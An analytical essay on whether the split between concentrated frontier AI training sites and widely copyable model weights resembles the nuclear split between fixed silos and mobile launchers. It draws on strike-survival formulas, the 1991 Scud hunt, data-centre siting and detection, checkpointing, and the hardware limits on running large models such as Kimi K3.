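# Concentrated AI Training and Dispersible Inference: Does the Split Resemble Missile Silos and Submarines?

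## Background: surviving a first strike, training a model and running one

Training an AI model sets its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. For the most capable models, this takes very large groups of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Inference, which means running the finished model to produce output, takes far fewer chips for each copy. The weights are computer files, so anyone who has them can duplicate them. A country under attack could therefore lose the sites where it trains models and still have working copies of the last model it finished.

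That prospect looks like an old arrangement in nuclear strategy. Nuclear states have kept some missiles in underground silos, whose positions their opponents know, and others on trucks and submarines, which opponents must find before they can attack them. In this comparison, training sites correspond to the silos, and scattered copies of a trained model correspond to the submarines.

The comparison depends on four premises. The first is that frontier training, which produces models among the most capable at a given date, needs a few large sites that an attacker can find. The second is that a finished model can run on many scattered machines. The third is that what survives an attack is worth having. The fourth is that the split between exposed and hidden parts works as the nuclear one does. Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. Many scattered machines might survive but together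 do too little work to matter in a war. They might also do plenty of work and deter nobody, since a missile submarine exists to retaliate and a surviving language model has no obvious way to do so.

### How fixed silos became vulnerable

Strategists judge a nuclear force by whether it could survive an attack and still retaliate. Weapons that could do so make up a second-strike force. An attack aimed at the opponent's weapons rather than its cities or economy is called counterforce. The classic account is Wohlstetter (1958), *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written at the American research institute RAND and published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1959. It argues that owning a few bombs is not enough to deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that if the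 bombers stood at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything short of a crater, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it.

Silos gave land-based missiles much stronger protection than any bomber had. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) reports that the 1,000 American silos for Minuteman missiles could withstand a blast pressure of up to 2,000 pounds per square inch, and that a half-megaton warhead produces that pressure out to roughly 300 metres. The warhead has to explode within that distance, called the lethal radius, to destroy the silo.

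Whether a warhead lands that close depends on its aiming error. Engineers express the error as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half of all shots fall. The standard formula for one warhead against one silo is:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

If shots scatter around the target in a bell curve, equally in every direction, the formula follows almost directly from the definition of the CEP. By definition, the chance of missing by more than one CEP is one half. For other distances, the chance is 0.5 raised to the square of the distance in CEPs, so the chance of missing by more than two CEPs is 0.5 to the power of four, or one in sixteen. The silo survives if the shot misses by more than the lethal radius, so the same calculation gives its chance of survival, and subtracting that from one gives the chance that it is destroyed. *Notes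 on Firing Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, cautions that the formula is only approximate when shots scatter more along the line of flight than across it.

Bunn and Tsipis applied it to the Soviet SS-19 missile, with an estimated CEP of 250 metres. The ratio of lethal radius to CEP is 300/250, or 1.2. Raising 0.5 to the power of 1.2 squared, or 1.44, gives about 0.37, so one warhead destroys the silo with a probability of 63 per cent. Two warheads both fail with a probability of 0.37 × 0.37, so together they destroy it 86 per cent of the time. But some missiles malfunction, and if only 75 per cent work, the figure for two warheads drops to 72 per cent, in line with the 70 to 75 per cent that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were quoting.

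Silos became vulnerable mainly because missiles became more accurate. A warhead's lethal radius grows only with the cube root of its explosive power, while the formula squares the ratio of that radius to CEP. Under the relation set out in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder, 2024), halving the aiming error therefore helps an attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Multiple warheads increased the threat. From the late 1960s, one missile could carry several warheads for separate targets. The Soviet SS-18 carried ten, so 200 of them could send two warheads to each of 1,000 silos. When the Soviet Union began testing a more accurate guidance system in 1977, American planners started to talk of a "window of vulnerability".

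Bunn and Tsipis thought the alarm overdone. A CEP just 10 per cent worse than peacetime tests suggested would cut the 72 per cent to 66. Dust and debris from the first explosion could destroy the second warhead on its way in. If every uncertain quantity went against the attacker, only 45 per cent of the silos would be destroyed, and a government considering an attack would weigh the worst plausible outcome as well as the expected one. Their doubts concerned the missiles of the early 1980s, though, and there is less room for doubt now. Snyder calculates that a single American or Russian nuclear warhead has a probability between 0.84 and 1.00 of destroying a silo. For a Tomahawk cruise missile with a conventional warhead, he gets about 0.98 against an American silo. That result is less certain, because his least favourable assumptions lower it to 0.59 and it assumes the missile has already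 got past any air defences.

The formula has no term for finding the silo, because the attacker knows where it is. In the end, the United States did little about the vulnerability of its silos. Snyder's explanation is that vulnerable silos did not make the whole arsenal vulnerable, and in 1983 about three quarters of American strategic forces were on submarines and bombers.

### Why mobile launchers and submarines are harder to destroy

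A missile truck has little armour. It survives because the attacker does not know where it will be when the warhead arrives. An intercontinental missile needs about half an hour to reach its target. In that time, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could get anywhere within 20 kilometres of where a satellite saw it, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker must either track the truck without a break, bombard the whole area, or keep a weapon near enough to strike within minutes. Submarines also move, and deep water hides them from cameras and radar.

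Missiles fired from moving platforms used to be less accurate because their starting position was less certain. Bunn and Tsipis gave this as one reason why the submarine missiles of their day could not be relied on to hit silos. Engineers have since removed most of that handicap, and Snyder assumes a CEP of 90 metres for the American Trident D5, a submarine missile.

The 1991 Gulf War was the best-known test of how hard it is to hunt mobile launchers. Iraq fired modified Scuds, which were Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, from trucks. It fired 26 of them towards Israel in the first week alone, according to *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a RAND study. Coalition leaders put great effort into the search because they feared that Israel would retaliate and that the Arab members would then leave the coalition. Their aircraft carried out roughly 1,500 strikes on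 targets connected with Iraqi missiles over 43 days, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study for the US Air Force. Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen's 1993 summary of the survey is excerpted on Frontline's *Weapons* page.

Aircrews reported destroying about eighty launchers, and special forces claimed some twenty more. Keaney and Cohen could not confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed even one. Most of the objects hit seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles that looked like launchers to infrared and radar sensors. Iraqi crews launched mostly at night and drove off to hiding places. Pilots already circling overhead saw a launch on 42 occasions, but they could locate the target well enough to release a weapon on only eight of them. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* reports that the terrain and Iraqi countermeasures also made the search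 extremely difficult for ground patrols. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, the naval analyst Norman Friedman complained that the air force had roamed freely over flat country and failed to find a handful of launchers that nobody had even masked.

The hunt may still have reduced Iraq's rate of fire. GulfLINK (1996), a US government collection of documents on the war, credits it with forcing Iraq down from an average of five launches a day in the first ten days to one a day in the remaining 33. Keaney and Cohen also record a general decline, without settling how much of it the hunt caused. Iraq may have had its own reasons to fire less. Still, a launcher in hiding is not firing, so pursuit can reduce any force's output even if the force survives. The launchers that did fire remained dangerous to the end. On 25 February a single missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran,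 in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 people.

Scholars have since disputed how far the lesson of 1991 extends. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Long and Green argue that most analysts have overrated mobile forces. They write that the United States built substantial means of tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and had successes that the scholarly literature has undervalued. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press make the broader claim that accurate weapons have undercut hardening and remote sensing has undercut concealment. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) extends the worry to a world where sensors are everywhere and software searches their data for signs of trucks and submarines.

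Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged Lieber and Press in an exchange of letters, *New Era or New Error?* (2018). Stefanick (2025) gives the most direct answer on submarines. He points out that a navy can use the technologies for finding an enemy's missile submarines to protect its own. He expects protection to improve faster than the threat, and missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least twenty years.

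The disagreement is about whether concealment or detection will improve faster, so the record of 1991 can't settle either forecast. Long and Green's evidence is historical and therefore firmer, but it concerns the United States, the searcher with the most money and the best sensors. One navy may easily find a submarine that another can't detect, so concealment always has to be measured against a particular opponent at a particular time.

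### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

Staying alive is only one of the things that a retaliatory force has to do. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles. The force must:

1. operate steadily in peacetime, at a cost the country can bear and without intolerable risks of accident or false alarm;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission;
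5. penetrate active defences, that is, fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
6. destroy the target in spite of passive defences such as shelters, dispersal and evacuation.

A weapon must clear all six hurdles, so one with a 90 per cent chance at each would succeed only about 53 per cent of the time. An intelligent enemy will also concentrate on the hurdle where the weapon is weakest. Wohlstetter's treatment of Polaris, the American missile submarine then in development, shows how a strength at one hurdle can bring a weakness at another. Polaris would be good at surviving an attack because it moved and hid, but communication was a severe problem, since an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the centres that sent them. Its small missiles carried fewer decoys to confuse defences and might fail against a sheltered population. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could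 kill half the inhabitants of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that about sixty would be needed if the city had good shelters.

He was also sceptical of dispersal on its own. A squadron of heavy bombers with its supporting aircraft cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while an intercontinental missile that could destroy it on the ground cost about sixteen million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. Each additional base cost the defender more than the extra weapon needed to destroy it cost the enemy. But this calculation assumes that the enemy knows where the bases are. A defender who can also hide the small sites has much better odds, because the attacker must then pay to find them too.

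In the AI comparison, the claim that a trained model can run on scattered machines concerns only the second hurdle. Power supply, communication and the usefulness of the surviving machines fall under the other hurdles.

### Counting the survivors

A simple formula puts hardening, hiding and numbers together. Suppose that a force occupies N sites, that the attacker finds each one with probability f, and that an attack destroys a site, once found, with probability k. The chance that any given site is both found and destroyed is f × k, so on average:

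survivors = N(1 − fk)

For a silo, f equals 1. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that two warheads have a 72 per cent chance of destroying a silo, so 280 of 1,000 Minuteman silos would survive on average. For a mobile launcher, k may be close to 1, and survival then depends mainly on f. The examples below use illustrative round numbers, and all of them assume that the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a site it finds.

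| Force | N | f | k | Average survivors | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites, all known | 20 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2 | 10% |
| Small sites, well hidden | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 910 | 91% |
| Small sites, half of them found | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 550 | 55% |
| Small sites, nearly all found | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 190 | 19% |

Having more sites does not by itself change the share that survives. If the attacker could find all 1,000 small sites, 10 per cent of them would remain, the same share as with the 20 large ones. But the attacker would need at least 1,000 weapons instead of at least 20, and would be less likely to destroy every site. The chance of destroying them all is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, with 20 known sites, and negligible with 1,000.

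This last comfort depends on sites failing independently of one another. If the attacker has to find each of the 1,000 well-hidden sites separately, the number of survivors will almost always be within 30 of the average of 910. If instead the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of stealing a list of every address and otherwise finds nothing, the average is still 910, but nine times out of ten all 1,000 sites survive, and one time in ten only about 100 do. Bunn and Tsipis made the same point about missiles. Random errors in 2,000 warheads even out, as 2,000 rolls of a die do, whereas an error common to the whole force is like a single roll. For machines that run the same software on the same power grid, shared failures deserve at least as much attention as the average.

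The formula also treats every site as equal and doesn't specify how many must survive. That number depends on the job, and a force with modest needs can tolerate heavy losses. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* cites an estimate that as few as 15 trucks a day on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos, could supply Hanoi's forces in the South. American aircraft flew as many as 450 sorties a day against the trail after October 1968, but it was still almost certain that 15 trucks would get through.

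### Training, inference and weights

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable settings, called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. To compute these probabilities, the computer combines the input with the weights through multiplication and addition, in a fixed order that the model's designers have chosen.

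Training begins with weights that are close to random, so the model's first predictions are worthless. The computer takes a batch of text, predicts each next token, and compares the predictions with the actual tokens. It then works out whether a slight increase or decrease in each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. By repeating this over trillions of tokens, the model learns a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning, because these help to predict text. Developers call this stage pretraining. They then fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. All the chips in a run work on one set of weights and must keep exchanging results, which is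 a large part of why developers gather them together.

Inference uses the same function but does not change the weights. A machine loads them into memory, then calculates one token at a time, adding each to the text before calculating the next. Two copies of a model on different continents can run independently.

A made-up example illustrates the difference in scale. Compute is the amount of computing work, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on numbers. As a rule of thumb, a model that uses all its weights for every token needs about two FLOP per weight to produce a token, and about six FLOP per weight for each token of training text. If such a model has 100 billion weights and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and producing one token takes about 2 × 10¹¹. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second could produce a token in a small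 fraction of a second, but would need about 190 years to train the model from scratch. The developer can shorten that only by using thousands of machines together.

The finished weights in this example, stored at one byte each, would fill 100 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying them costs almost nothing, and every copy is as good as the original. Capability is what one running copy of a model can do, and capacity is how much work all the running copies can do together. An attack that destroyed nine tenths of the machines would cut capacity by nine tenths but leave capability intact, as long as one copy of the weights and a machine large enough to run it survived. Nobody can replace a lost warhead by copying a file. A country that kept its copies but lost its training sites would still have its finished model, but it would need the thousands of machines again to build a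 stronger one.

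## Why frontier training is gathered in a few visible sites

Developers gather their chips mainly to finish training quickly. The made-up model with 100 billion weights would need 190 years of work from one machine, so a developer who wants it within three months has to run about 770 machines at once. Fewer machines could do the same work over a longer time, but training runs seldom last more than six months, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article from the research institute Epoch AI, because the hardware and software go out of date and no company wants to release an obsolete model. Developers have added chips instead. Training the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took 8 chips and 12 hours. Training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 16,000 chips and two months.

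### How thousands of chips share one run

A language model does its calculations in successive stages called layers. Epoch AI describes four ways of dividing this work among chips, and large runs combine several of them:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch of text.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips handle different layers.
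- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the multiplications inside one layer.
- Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, which use a small part of their weights for each token. Different chips hold different parts.

Falcon-180B, an open model from Abu Dhabi, was trained on 4,096 chips. Training used 64 copies of the model, each split into 8 groups of layers, with each group split among 8 chips.

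The made-up model could use 12 × 8 × 8, or 768 chips. Suppose that each batch contains 4 million tokens. Training on 10 trillion tokens then takes 2.5 million steps, and a 90-day run allows about 3.1 seconds for each. In every step:

1. Each of the 12 copies takes one twelfth of the batch and predicts the next token throughout it.
2. Each copy works backwards from its errors to find its gradient, a list with one correction for every weight.
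3. The copies exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every copy applies the averaged correction, so that all 12 are identical again before the next step begins.

The eight chips that share a layer communicate most with one another, because they must combine results after every one or two multiplications. Epoch AI's example assumes 120 layers, four exchanges per layer in each step, and a delay of 9 microseconds per exchange. The 480 exchanges then take about 4 milliseconds, a negligible part of a 3.1-second step. But light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through glass fibre. If the eight chips were that far apart, the same exchanges would take 2.4 seconds, equal to more than three quarters of the original step.

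Gradients cause a different difficulty because of their size. At two bytes per correction, the made-up model's gradient is 200 gigabytes. Inside one building, each chip in a copy sends only its own sixty-fourth, about 3 gigabytes, over its own cable, which takes about 0.06 seconds at 50 gigabytes a second. If half of the copies were in another city, all 200 gigabytes would have to share the line between the two sites, which would take 20 seconds at 10 gigabytes a second. The chips would then spend most of the run idle. Still, a run is easiest to divide between copies, because they exchange gradients only once per step. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that Google has already combined several data centres in this way for its Gemini models.

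No copy can start the next step until the last gradient arrives, so one slow chip or cable delays all the others. If each of 16,000 chips has a one-in-10,000 chance of lagging in a given step, the chance that at least one lags is about 80 per cent. Engineers therefore want short, fast and nearly identical connections, which are easiest to get by putting the machines side by side.

### Memory, repairs and checkpoints

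Training also takes more memory than running the finished model. For each weight, the chips usually store two copies of the weight at different levels of precision, its current correction, and two running averages of past corrections that help set the size of the next one. This typically totals 16 bytes per weight, or 1.6 terabytes for the made-up model. The Nvidia H100, which analysts use as a standard unit, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so training even one copy of the model would take at least 20 of these chips working almost as a single machine.

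Physical layout also helps explain why frontier training is concentrated. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines what a training run on 100,000 H100s would require. The copper cables between racks work only up to about 3 metres, and the optical links in the first layer of the network reach roughly 50 metres. The cluster also needs hundreds of network switches, and technicians have to reseat faulty connectors or clean dust off the fibre by hand.

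Large training clusters need frequent repair. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. If interruptions grow in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

Developers cope by regularly saving checkpoints, which are files that record the weights, the running averages and the position in the training data. After a fault, the chips reload the latest checkpoint and continue. If Meta had saved hourly and every interruption had sent the run back to its last checkpoint, it would have lost half an hour each time on average, or almost nine of the 54 days in total. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, it would have lost a day and a half. Ordinary breakdowns thus give developers a strong reason to save often, whether or not they expect an attack.

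### The largest sites

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The table lists the five largest. One H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one H100 chip.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
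|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

These five sites account for about 28 per cent of the total power capacity of all 99. Abilene provides more computing with less power than New Carlisle because the two use different chips.

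The ranking changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing performance at one site had doubled about every seven months since 2024. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, more slowly because newer chips do more work per watt.

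Much larger sites are under construction. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) projects that the Memphis site will reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents and 1,531 megawatts in the first quarter of 2027. In June, Epoch AI projected 2 million at Goodnight, a site for Google DeepMind, by October 2027, and 3.5 million at QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa a month later. When Epoch AI launched its data-centre database, it estimated that on current trends the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 700,000 more than projected for Colossus 2.

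Projected dates often slip, though. In June, Epoch AI expected QTS Cedar Rapids to have 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026 and Prometheus to have a million by October. At the end of November, QTS Cedar Rapids was not among the five largest sites, and Prometheus had 770,000.

The number of sites that could host a frontier run depends on the size of the run. In early June 2026, Epoch AI listed about 25 sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, the scale that Teague and colleagues took for a frontier run. Only four had more than half a million. The number of sites that could train a given model also grows as the model ages. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could already complete 23 training runs a month, each using as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Fairwater Atlanta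 then had about 370,000 H100-equivalents, so each run would occupy roughly 16,000 of them for a month. Dozens of sites have that many. The premise that training needs a few large sites therefore holds for models at the current frontier but weakens steadily as models age.

### How compute divides between countries

Most of this hardware is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 there and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. The Chinese ownership figure is lower than the 10 per cent partly because it is based on who bought the chips rather than where they ended up.

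China's sites are also much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about one eighteenth of Colossus 2's total. Alibaba's Zhangbei site had about 130,000 in January 2026. Smuggling makes the national total uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a total near 2 million, and Colossus 2 alone now has almost three quarters as much.

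The United States could lose the most in a single strike, but several companies there own sites large enough for a frontier run, so destroying one would leave the others working. China has far fewer such sites to fall back on, at least among those that outsiders have identified.

### How outsiders find the sites

A data centre of several hundred megawatts is hard to overlook. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the institute's researchers start with news reports, company announcements and social media, then examine commercial satellite images. Rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. In one case, the researchers knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched images of the county for the site. They found a large area of freshly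 cleared land and identified it by its buildings, which resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

Public records supplement satellite images. Backup generators burn diesel, so American sites normally need air-quality permits, which local governments often publish. Applications can include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Power supply can also reveal a site. SpaceXAI, for example, installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi. Construction takes many months, and free satellite images are good enough to show when land clearing begins.

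A site's size is harder to judge than its location. Epoch AI's researchers estimate it from the number and type of cooling units. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they at first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI reports that about 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These errors give a site little protection, because an attacker needs its location more than the exact number of chips.

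A government with access to sales records could also estimate how many advanced AI chips a country has, since fewer than 20 factories can make them, according to Scher and Thiergart. But these records locate chips only roughly. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, but the trade records don't show which buildings the servers went to.

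In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. 404 Media reported that Epoch's estimate a year earlier was 15 per cent. The uncovered share does not show how many large sites are hidden, because Epoch concentrates on the United States and on data centres that opened in 2024 or later, and gives priority to the biggest. Epoch says that sites under 100 megawatts are the most likely to escape notice. A national intelligence service could find at least as much as Epoch does with public data, because it also has better satellites, human sources and intercepted communications.

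Smaller sites are harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 5,500 American homes. The world already has around 500 data centres with more than 10 megawatts each, and in 2024 more than 80 per cent of data centre electricity went to work other than AI. A site with 5,000 AI chips can therefore look like any other data centre. Such a site also becomes less conspicuous each year, because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as they did the year before. After two years, the same computing performance would need only about 2.3 megawatts. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend that treaty inspectors track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding buildings. Teague and colleagues, who studied only underwater data centres, conclude that a rich state could secretly train a frontier model in them only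 by accepting large costs and delays.

In the formula for average survivors, f is the chance that the attacker finds a site. It is close to 1 for the largest training sites, as it is for silos. It could be much lower for a site of a few megawatts, but nobody outside the intelligence services has a good estimate of it.

### Final runs and the rest of development

The term "training site" can mislead, because the available accounts suggest that developers use most of their research and development computing for work other than training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on this computing with the cost of the final runs that produced their released models. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed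 their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, and models that the companies never released.

The estimates are rough. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted the number of operations used to train each model into chip-hours and assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Much of MiniMax's figure depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the company's video models, its share falls to about 12 per cent. The percentages are also shares of spending rather than of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation. None of the three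 figures covers 2026. Even so, final runs would take up most of the spending only if they cost more than twice Denain and Wu's estimate at MiniMax, four times at Z.ai and five times at OpenAI.

Much of this other work does not need a giant site, which matters for the first premise. Generating training data is mainly inference, so each machine can work on its own, and small experiments need only small groups of chips. But developers also test ideas at close to full scale before committing to them, and those tests need the same fast connections as the final run. Denain and Wu's figures show what the companies bought but not where the work took place. If a developer does most of its research at the same large sites, an attack would stop that research along with the large training runs. Research spread over smaller sites could continue after the attack, although the developer would have nowhere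 to carry out the next very large run.

### What a strike in the middle of a run destroys

If an attack wrecks a training site on day 60 of a 90-day run, the developer loses the chips, the network, the power equipment and any other work in progress there. It may also lose the first 60 days of training if the checkpoints are stored only at the site. If it has a recent copy elsewhere, it loses only the training done since that copy was made, which could be minutes or hours of work.

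Keeping such a copy takes little storage or transfer time. A checkpoint of the made-up model, at 12 bytes per weight, takes up 1.2 terabytes, and a 10-gigabyte-per-second line could send it to another city in two minutes. A checkpoint of a model twenty times as large would take 40 minutes.

The checkpoint preserves progress but can't replace the machines. The run needs another 30 days of computing at the original scale. If the largest surviving site is a quarter of the size, with similar chips and software, finishing there would take about 120 days, and starting over would take 360 days. A developer with no large site left could still use the checkpoint. After 60 days of pretraining, it would already be a working model, though weaker than planned, and fine-tuning on a much smaller group of machines could make it useful.

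Each copy of the weights gives a thief another chance to steal them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre would make it easier to monitor how people use a model. Applying the same restriction to training would keep every checkpoint at the one site an attacker is most likely to hit.

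## The smallest machine that can run a trained model

A copy of the weights kept in another city survives a strike on the training site, but it is useful only if some machine can load it and produce output at a tolerable speed. How widely a country can scatter its models depends on how small that machine can be. Copies could sit in millions of homes if a gaming computer is enough, but in far fewer places if the model needs a full rack of data-centre chips. Whether a machine can run a single copy fast enough depends mainly on how many weights its memory can hold and how quickly its processors can read them.

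### The memory and speed limits

Engineers call weights "parameters" when they count them. Each parameter takes a fixed number of bits, and a byte has eight bits, so:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

The made-up model takes up 100 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Rounding the trained weights to 4 bits halves that to 50 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The machine also needs room for software and for the model's working record of the conversation, which in most models grows with every token. Epoch AI calculated that the RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters at roughly 4 bits each. The weights would take up 61 per cent of the memory, a record of 8,000 tokens 30 per cent, and software the rest.

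The speed limit comes from reading the weights. To produce a token, the processor has to fetch from memory every weight that the token uses, which gives a ceiling for one user:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

Bandwidth is the number of bytes that the processor can read from memory each second. The RTX 5090, the 4090's successor, reads about 1.8 terabytes a second. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 17 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so the card can read all of it about 100 times a second. For each token, the card takes almost ten milliseconds to read the model and less than one to do the arithmetic. A machine that answers many users at once can read each weight once for the whole group, so its total output can far exceed the most it could produce for one user.

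In a dense model, every token uses every weight, so a larger model needs more memory and runs more slowly. A mixture-of-experts model avoids much of the slowdown. Most of its layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The processor doesn't read the other experts or calculate with them, but they have to stay in memory because the next token may need them. Such a model therefore needs the memory of a very large model but only the bandwidth and arithmetic of a much smaller one.

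*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, includes two models that show the effect. One is dense and has 32 billion parameters. The other is a mixture-of-experts model that has 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. The two take up nearly the same amount of memory, but on an RTX 5090 the upper limit on speed is about 100 tokens a second for the dense model and about 800 for the mixture-of-experts model.

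### Kimi K3 on one server

Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is a far larger mixture-of-experts model. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. A blog post, *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), quotes the more exact counts of 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion from the company's technical report.

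K3 has 93 layers, and 92 of them contain 896 experts each. For each token, the router picks 16 experts in each of those 92 layers. The dimensions on the model card imply about 33 million weights per expert, or 2.72 trillion in all the experts together, which is 98 per cent of the model. A token uses about 49 billion of these weights, plus almost all of the 57 billion weights outside the experts. By the rule of thumb of two operations per active weight, K3 needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, the same as the made-up model with 100 billion weights, although K3's files are more than 15 times as large.

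At 4 bits per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes, but the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the files and measured 1,560.94 gigabytes. The files are larger partly because only the experts are stored in 4-bit form. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a guide to running the model, lists the other weights at 16 bits. The 4-bit format also adds a shared scaling factor for every 32 weights, which raises the experts' average to 4.25 bits per weight. The experts therefore take up 1,446 gigabytes and everything else about 115, for a total of 1,561.

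The mixture of formats matters even more for speed. The machine reads about 137 gigabytes per token, compared with the 52 gigabytes that 104 billion active weights would take up at 4 bits each. The experts account for only 26 of the 137 gigabytes, and the rest consists of 16-bit weights that every token uses. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can read about 64 terabytes a second in total, which limits one user to about 470 tokens a second. If K3 were a dense model with files of the same size, the limit would be about 40.

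Real machines fall well short of this. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, reports 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 GB300s, which are B300s paired with an Nvidia processor. The ceiling for 16 chips is about 930. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from the rival team LMSYS, reports 113, probably on eight chips, the number in most of its other tests. For each token, the chips must work through 93 attention layers and 92 layers of experts, combining partial results along the way. Fifteen rounds of software changes raised LMSYS's speed from 44 tokens a second to 113, and the largest group of gains came from faster exchanges between chips.

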